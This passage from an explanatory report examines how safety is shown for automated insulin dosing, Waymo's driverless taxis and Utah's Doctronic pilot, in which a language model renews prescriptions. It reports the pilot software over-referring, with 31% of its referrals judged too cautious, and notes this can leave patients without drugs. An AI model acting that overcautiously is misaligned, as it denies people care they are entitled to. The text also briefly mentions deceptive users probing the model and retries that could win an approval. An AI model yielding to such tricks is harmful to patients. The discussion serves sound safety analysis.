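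For the guard, this means replacing the single sensitivity of 50 with a range, say 30 to 70, and allowing for a sensor error of up to 15 mg/dL. At a reading of 200 with no active insulin, the true value could be as low as 185. To keep glucose above 70 in the worst case, the guard can permit (185 − 70)/70 = 1.6 units, compared with 2.4 under the original rule. The patient who exercised now stays safe because their sensitivity of 65 lies within the range.

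The new rule leaves the patient with high glucose for longer. At a reading of 300, it permits 3.1 units. If this patient's sensitivity is really 30, glucose falls only to about 208, and the guard cannot allow much more insulin until that dose wears off. With a wide enough range, the guard would permit almost no insulin. It would then satisfy any rule against overdoses while the patient became dangerously ill, so the specification also has to require enough insulin.

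A commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative. The commenter approved of monitoring systems in use, but thought a guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring is still useful then, because it checks the assumptions behind the proof. Ammann proposes a monitor for this reason, as do Malhotra and colleagues, and GlucOS already has one that checks for unexplained falls in glucose. The criticism of the models is harder to dismiss. Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Insulin dosing falls between the two, because scientists understand the hormone well but cannot predict when someone will suddenly exert themselves.

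Researchers need statistics to determine how wide the range of sensitivities must be. Suppose they want to show that a patient's sensitivity falls outside the range on fewer than one day in 1,000. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 days of records without an exception, which 100 people could supply in a month. They would probably need more, because one person's days resemble each other and future patients may differ from those studied. Because the records describe patients' bodies, they would remain useful after developers replaced the network, whereas a trial that measures a particular network's overdoses would have to be repeated.

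## Driverless cars: crash rates and traffic rules

Researchers could learn little about rare overdoses from 300 hours of insulin dosing, but driverless taxis cover enough miles for analysts to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs such taxis in several US cities, and its rate of injury crashes is less than a fifth of the human rate. Yet from September 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

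### Counting deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the zero-failure bound gives

miles needed = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

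A fleet of driverless cars that covers about 275 million miles without a death has shown with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to show that its rate was lower.

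By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's published safety data. That is almost the distance RAND calculated, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts here because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets.

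Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. A fleet with so few serious crashes probably kills fewer people too, but there is not yet enough data to confirm this. Waymo also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

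### The crash comparison

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%).

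Waymo now applies the same method to all 271.3 million miles. It counts its own crashes from the reports that US law requires, including crashes that other drivers caused. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, assuming that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

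The table shows the main types of injury crash. The intervals are calculated from Waymo crash counts, with the human figures taken as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
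| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Another driver probably hit the Waymo in most of these collisions. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

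The overall result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo paper that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

### Doubts about the human benchmark

The intervals in the table allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The adjustment for unreported crashes could introduce such an error, because it is a national estimate that may not suit each city. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage is still 74%, down from 82%.

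The independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a smaller figure with a different method. The researchers judged which driverless-car crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The result depends on these judgements. If the researchers had counted twice as many crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 36%.

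Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with the institute's figure of 35%. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to busy districts. Streetsblog suggests that the institute's figure may be lower because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo can partly answer the related objection that its cars are newer than most. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models driven by people.

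Waymo's taxis travel empty between passengers, so fewer people are on board to be injured. However, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the Waymo.

Waymo combines the data from all its software releases, a limitation that matters more for the school buses. Each release can behave differently, and a fault that lasts two months has little effect on an average over several years. The company points out that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. It relies on separate tests to approve each release.

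### Driving past stopped school buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how a Waymo came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

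NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

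Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed an update that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. It formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after all of them had received the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, and that it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

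The violations continued. The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had counted 24 by January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry that month.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case, on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars with unusual situations. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

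In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The update therefore did not end the problem, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen, because the period after the update was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before it and 30 in the eight school months after it, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4.

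Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations never lead to a citation. The new inquiry does not mean the update was defective.

### Why the crash rate did not reveal the problem

A low crash rate is compatible with frequent violations if the situation is rare and a violation seldom injures anyone. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles, or 50 times per million miles. It illegally passes one bus in ten, and one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Then

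injury crashes from passing buses = 50 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 per million miles

Waymo's rate for all injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles. In this example, even a car that illegally passed every school bus would raise that rate by less than 1%, well within the statistical uncertainty. Streetsblog likewise criticizes the independent study for covering only collisions, which leaves out illegally passed buses and blocked emergency vehicles.

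To measure how often this fault occurs, investigators must divide the number of violations by the number of times a car encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's 24 violations would mean a failure rate of one in ten if the cars had 240 encounters, or one in a thousand if they had 24,000. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Testing a repair takes many encounters too. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one school bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. At one encounter every 20,000 miles, that would take about 60 million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo can collect encounters faster by staging them, and it tested its cars with Austin's school buses in December 2025. But staged encounters may leave out the conditions that cause violations on a busy street.

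A software fault can also affect the whole fleet at once. A person who ignores school buses doesn't make other drivers ignore them, but Waymo's August release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars.

### A safe distance that engineers can prove

An alternative to counting violations is to prove that the planning software, which chooses the car's movements, always obeys a rule. The best-known proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS turns principles of careful driving into formulas that a runtime guard can use to check a planned movement before the car makes it.

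For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond, and during that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The safe distance is the distance the rear car travels before braking (the first two terms), plus its braking distance (the third term), minus the front car's braking distance (the last term), or zero if the result is negative.

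Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

The proof starts from the moment when the gap falls to d. From then on, the rule requires the rear car to respond within ρ seconds and brake at b_min or harder. Since d allows for the worst the front car can do within the stated limit, the rear car stops before reaching the front car. The proof covers every combination of speeds, which no road test could do.

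The proof assumes that the rear car has correct measurements of the distance and both speeds. Suppose the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors report 20. The formula then gives a safe distance of 40.4 metres, but the true speed requires 51.3, so a car that keeps 40.4 metres is about 11 metres too close. If the sensors don't detect the front car, the software doesn't apply the formula to it.

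Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors recognised this problem and proposed combining three sensing systems, so that a dangerous error would require at least two to fail together. If each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, two fail in the same hour about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software also applies here, because heavy rain or an unusual vehicle may confuse several sensors at once.

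The safe-distance formula would not have stopped the cars in Austin from passing school buses, since a car can do so while keeping a safe distance from everything. Engineers would need a separate rule, such as "never drive past a school bus while the software registers its stop signals as active". A verifier applied to the August planning software should have found a counterexample to this rule, because the software could prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. Proving that the software followed the rule would not have prevented the incident on 12 January, when the car received the wrong answer about the signals and acted on it.

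### Joining a proof to a measured error rate

Engineers can combine a proof about planning with a statistical test of perception, the part of the system that identifies what is around the car. If perception errors exceed what the proof allows on at most a fraction p of trips, and the car is proved safe on all other trips, then the probability of failure on a trip is at most p. This bound, which applies to any proof whose assumptions may be false, is pessimistic here because most large perception errors would do no harm.

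The share p has to refer to a whole trip. If testers instead measure one error per 10,000 camera images, a car that takes ten images a second could make 3.6 errors an hour, which would make the bound on the probability of failure in an hour useless.

Testers also have to decide how large an error the proof should allow. Conformal prediction, a statistical method surveyed in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), sets this limit from past errors. If testers record the largest distance error on each of 999 trips and sort the results from smallest to largest, the next trip's largest error will be no greater than the 990th value with a probability of at least 99%. If that value is 1.5 metres, the planner can add 1.5 metres to the safe distance and keep a measured gap of 41.9 metres instead of 40.4. The chance of a failure on the next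 trip is then at most 1%, if the proof's other assumptions hold.

This works for any perception system, including a neural network that nobody understands, but it assumes the next trip comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The 99% is also an average over possible sets of recorded trips, so one unlucky set can give a limit that is too low. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, testers need at least 9,999 trips.

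Even that would be weak evidence compared with Waymo's crash record. If a trip averages five miles, one failure in 10,000 trips is 20 failures per million miles, about 30 times Waymo's rate of injury crashes. The combined method is more useful before a fleet has driven many miles, or after a software change, when the old crash record may no longer apply.

### Testing only what the proof leaves out

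The *ScenicProver* paper (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this kind of combination and checks the resulting argument. Its main example is a simplified emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

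When both guarantees apply, the median must be accurate too. Suppose the true distance is 40 metres, the radar reads 39.5, the laser 40.4 and the camera 90. The median is 40.4. Whatever the camera reads, the median can't be further from the truth than the worse of the two good readings. In snow, the laser might read 70, which would make the median 70, an error of 30 metres.

Vin and colleagues therefore prove that perception is accurate in the guaranteed conditions and use simulated tests for the rest. Each component has a contract, as in the process proposed for medical-device software. For example, the controller must brake fully if the measured distance is below a danger threshold. The program then combines the proofs, assumptions and test results into a probability for the whole system. In both case studies, the braking system and a drone, this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the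 whole system with the same amount of computation.

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 simulations of the whole system without a failure give an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000. If the proof covers 80% of driving, all 10,000 tests can go to the other 20%, and the limit for the whole system falls to 0.2 × 3/10,000, or 0.6 in 10,000. But if the car moves to a city where snow and narrow vehicles, which the proof doesn't cover, make up 60% of driving, the limit triples, even if every component works as before. The calculation also assumes that the manufacturers' guarantees are true and that the simulator represents real traffic.

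Contracts also let engineers re-check only the components that an update changed, but Waymo's August release shows the risk of doing so. The release changed the prediction software, while an older feature, which keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, caused the violations. Re-testing the prediction software alone would have revealed the fault only if its contract covered how to treat a school bus that the car had stopped for.

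### When the surroundings change

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure whether the assumptions about perception still hold in a new environment. They first record how often a vision system makes errors of various sizes in each situation, and give each frequency a range instead of a single value. A verifier then finds β, the highest probability of an unsafe outcome that any frequencies within the ranges could produce. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the frequencies there also lie within the ranges.

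Suppose the original data put the share of correct position estimates between 93% and 97%. In a new city, the system is correct in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies within that range is about 80%, because 200 cases leave much uncertainty. With 1,900 correct out of 2,000, the probability is over 99.9%. If fog reduces the number correct to 170 out of 200, the probability is almost zero, so the original guarantee no longer gives any assurance.

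The resulting guarantee has two parts. For example, there may be an 80% probability that the model fits the new city and, if it does, at most a 1% chance of an unsafe trip. Adding the 20% risk that the model doesn't fit to the 1% gives a pessimistic limit of 21% on the chance of an unsafe trip. Peper and colleagues report the two figures separately so engineers can see whether they need a better controller or more data from the new city.

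The team tested the method on a synthetic route-following task and on a simulated car that uses images to find its position while climbing a hill. The method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. Both tasks are far simpler than city traffic, and the method assumes that engineers know exactly how the controller works and how the vehicle moves. It also requires the true positions in the new environment, so someone must collect and label data there before the guarantee applies.

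With all of these methods, the average error rate can be low even when the error rate in a particular situation is high. A car's perception system might fail on only one trip in 10,000 and still misread one stopped school bus in ten. To support a rule about school buses, testers have to measure errors at school buses specifically and include the remote assistants' answers in that measurement.

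## Language models that renew prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to question patients who want a prescription renewed and to recommend whether to renew it. The software uses large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. They write their answers one word or part of a word at a time. Testers can compare the distance a driverless car measures with the true distance, but they have no such reference for a conversation with a patient.

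The software is eventually meant to issue most renewals without a doctor deciding on each one. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The pilot was still in that phase seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Utah and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal process. The patient opens an account, and an outside service confirms their identity. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose. Doctronic then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a US network that shares pharmacy records. If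 the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.

The software asks patients why they take the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and they have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

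The permitted list has 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

### Fixed rules and measured rates

Some of these safeguards are deterministic and others depend on an error rate.

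| Safeguard | Kind of check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drug list, with no controlled substances | Deterministic | The list includes a drug it should not |
| Same dose and schedule as the latest record | Deterministic | A doctor has stopped the drug, but the record still shows it |
| Limits on length and number of renewals | Deterministic | The patient's health changes between visits |
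| Identity check and photograph of the label | A fixed comparison that relies on image recognition | The software misreads the label |
| Questions about symptoms and side effects | Statistical | The model misunderstands an answer or fails to ask |
| Doctor's review of each renewal | Statistical | The doctor never sees a fact that the AI did not collect |
| Monthly review of a sample | Statistical | A rare error falls outside the sample |

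Engineers can prove that a simple program rejects every drug outside the list, whatever the language model writes. This check matters most when someone tries to trick the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users behaved deceptively. The office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed, and pointed to "hard stops" that prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances.

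A rule can only enforce the list it has. The original list included butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can cause dependence, although the agreement was meant to cover drugs with low potential for abuse. It also included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The state has since removed both. Most entries give only a drug's name and uses, not its form or dose. US labelling limits ketorolac tablets, for example, to five days of treatment, so a 30-day renewal could make sense only for another form, such as eye drops.

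Fixed rules could also check for drug interactions. The 192 entries on the list form 18,336 pairs, few enough for pharmacists to review in a complete table, although patients also take drugs that aren't on the list. The agreement makes interactions part of the AI's assessment and doesn't require such a table.

Rules are harder to apply to generated text, because a program first has to extract the drug, dose and schedule. Suppose the model correctly enters one tablet a day in the dose field but adds the instruction "take two tablets each morning". A check on the dose field passes, and the patient may take twice the intended amount. In a safer design, an ordinary program copies the drug, dose and instructions from the existing record, and the model only chooses between renewal and referral. The model then cannot invent a dose, though it can still approve a drug that the patient should stop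 taking.

### What 250 reviewed cases can show

The agreement has three phases. Doctors were to review renewals for the first 250 patients before they were issued, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can enter the second phase, and the office must approve the move.

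If doctors find no errors in 250 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 0.0119, or about 1.2%

Whether that is low enough depends on the number of renewals. The office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, which is roughly 550,000 people. If one in ten of them used the service to renew one drug every 90 days, it would handle about 220,000 renewals a year. An error rate of 1.2% would mean about 2,600 errors a year. The true rate may be far lower, but to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, or 22 errors a year, doctors would need to review about 30,000 cases without finding an error.

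Also, the limit covers only a group's average error rate, which can hide a risky drug. The original list has nine classes of drugs, and the cardiovascular class has more than 40 entries. If the state uses these classes as its groups and one drug makes up 2% of the renewals in its class, doctors will review about five renewals of that drug before the class advances. If they find no errors in five renewals, the upper limit on the drug's error rate is still 45%.

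The 250 prescriptions may also come from fewer than 250 patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the software misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with each of that person's drugs, so renewals for the same patient are not independent.

Accounts of the second phase differ. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal soon after it is issued, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of them. If no errors were detected in 1,000 renewals, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.3% with full review and 3% with a 10% sample. In either case, a patient may have taken the drug before a doctor sees the mistake.

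The sampling in the third phase is better at tracking common errors than at finding rare ones. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000, or about ten a month. A 5% sample has a 39% chance of including at least one of those mistakes, and a 10% sample has a 63% chance.

### The medical board's objection

Utah waived only its own rules for the pilot. The federal Food and Drug Administration has separate device rules but has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

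In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care.

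That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it does not apply to the later ones, in which the software issues renewals before any doctor has seen them. The American College of Physicians objected to that step in particular, arguing in its letter that a doctor may discover a worsening illness or a complication of the drug when a patient asks for more pills.

The state and the board have since formed a joint working group. In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Another company, Legion Health, plans to start renewing psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients by the end of 2026. A clinician will check each of its first 250 requests before the renewal goes through (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M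 to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

### How often doctors agreed with the software

Doctronic's application cited a study in which its AI and human clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. The study covered 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone and did not test renewals. Pavelle and his co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, were among its authors. With four disagreements in 500 cases, the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate is 1.8%. The AI and the clinicians gave the same main diagnosis in only 81% of cases, so they must often have agreed on a treatment while disagreeing about the illness. That may be harmless for minor complaints, many of which have similar treatments, but it makes the 99.2% a poor guide to how well the software would manage long-term drugs.

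The first results for renewals came out in May 2026 and cover five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. For 100 requests, the numbers are roughly as follows.

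| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 66 |
| Software recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 4 |
| Software recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 2 |
| Software refers the case, doctor agrees | 19 |
| Software refers the case, doctor finds this too cautious | 9 |

The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the software on about 86% of its recommendations. The 3% that neither doctor approved would not necessarily have harmed anyone. But if the state counted them as errors, seven such cases in 250 would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 5%, compared with 1.2% if there were no errors.

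State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This supports the software, but disagreements with the AI could still be more serious than those between doctors. Doctronic rated the risk in each disputed case, and in the first three months none was above "minor-to-moderate". All these figures come from the company's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

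Another weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on blood thinners about recent falls, the doctor would not know about one and could approve a dangerous renewal. The same problem arises in radiotherapy when two dose calculations start from the same wrong scan.

### What the rules cannot see

Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The office's memo lists what a full health record would add, including laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, pregnancy, allergic reactions and notes from a hospital stay. If a hospital doctor has told a patient to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy record, a rule that compares the renewal request with that record would always pass the request.

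The memo discusses requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full record or, failing that, to have the patient speak to a doctor. It recommends only that the software encourage patients to provide the record or speak to a doctor, and record why they decline. One argument is that other services also renew drugs with limited information. For instance, pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency 30-day supply of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The memo acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because missing information matters most for long-term illnesses.

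Its other argument was that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. This is hard to reconcile with the list itself, which includes the diabetes drug metformin and five statins. The memo's own examples of useful laboratory results include kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins.

For some riskier drugs, the memo proposed new fixed rules:

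- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits.
- The software could never renew a short, tapering course of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.
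- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at day 90.

A program can check whether a blood test is on file and how old it is, and engineers can prove that the program never releases a renewal without a test on file. They can also prove that it handles the screening questions correctly if patients answer by ticking boxes. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 combinations of answers, so a tester can try them all. The proof still assumes that patients know the answers and give them honestly.

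Strict rules also produce false alarms. Clinicians override from about 50% to more than 90% of the drug-safety alerts in ordinary prescribing software, depending on the system, mostly because few of the alerts matter to the particular patient. Suppose 10 of 1,000 renewal requests are dangerous, and a set of rules flags 9 of them along with 20% of the safe ones. Doctors then receive 207 alerts, of which 9 are for dangerous requests. If they override 90% of the alerts without distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones, about eight of the nine flagged dangerous requests go through. If extra alerts lead doctors to stop reading them, adding a rule can make the system less safe.

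Doctors in the Utah pilot judged 31% of the software's referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that state officials think caution suits a new system and "aren't rushing" to reduce it. But caution can harm patients if it leaves them without their drugs. The memo cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

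Testers could measure how much the rules contribute by running the same requests through the software with the rules on and off. If they planted 200 dangerous requests and the model approved 20 by itself but only 5 with the rules on, the rules would have stopped three-quarters of the model's mistakes. The reported Utah results do not include such a comparison. The test would cover only the types of error that the testers thought to plant.

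### Why nobody can prove the model's answers correct

Proof works for the program around the language model, but existing methods cannot show that the model will judge every patient's message correctly. One reason is that large language models typically have billions of adjustable numbers, while the best verifier in the 2026 competition had trouble with small image networks that share their basic design, the transformer. Another is the number of possible inputs, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for a message of 100 word pieces, each from a vocabulary of 50,000.

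The other obstacle is the lack of a specification, which faster computers would not solve. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could state a property as a range of distances and a permitted advisory. For a prescription, they would have to define in logic every message that describes a side effect serious enough to need a doctor. A patient with internal bleeding may write "my stools have been black", "it looks like tar" or "my stomach's been off since Tuesday".

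The usual robustness property for images, that a very small change should not alter the answer, does not apply to text either. "I am now taking ibuprofen" and "I am not taking ibuprofen" differ by one letter, but for a patient on a blood thinner, only the first calls for a referral, because ibuprofen and a blood thinner together can cause bleeding.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by replacing free text with fixed questions, but the system will then miss anything the questions don't cover. A combined design asks the fixed questions first and then lets the patient write freely. The language model can refer a case but cannot cancel a referral that a rule has made. Engineers can therefore prove that no message will cancel a rule's referral, and testers only have to measure how many additional dangers the model catches.

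### The same request can get a different answer

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Most chatbots then choose at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable word, which should give the same answer every time.

Answers can still vary at that setting. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding errors. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. In a system such as Doctronic's, where several AI components work together, a change in one component's wording can also change what the next one does. Operators can prevent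 this variation by fixing the order of the calculations, which usually slows the system somewhat.

A single test run may not reveal how the software treats a borderline case, because its answer can vary between runs. Suppose it refers a certain request to a doctor in 90% of runs and approves it in 10%. A test that runs the request once will probably record a correct referral, but a patient who submits it five times has a 41% chance of at least one approval.

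Testers can estimate such rates by running each case many times. To prevent retries, a deterministic rule in the program blocks further requests for a drug after a referral until a doctor has decided. The identity check also prevents the patient from trying again with a second account. If the model's output were perfectly repeatable, retrying with the same wording would give the same result, but changing a word could still give a different one.

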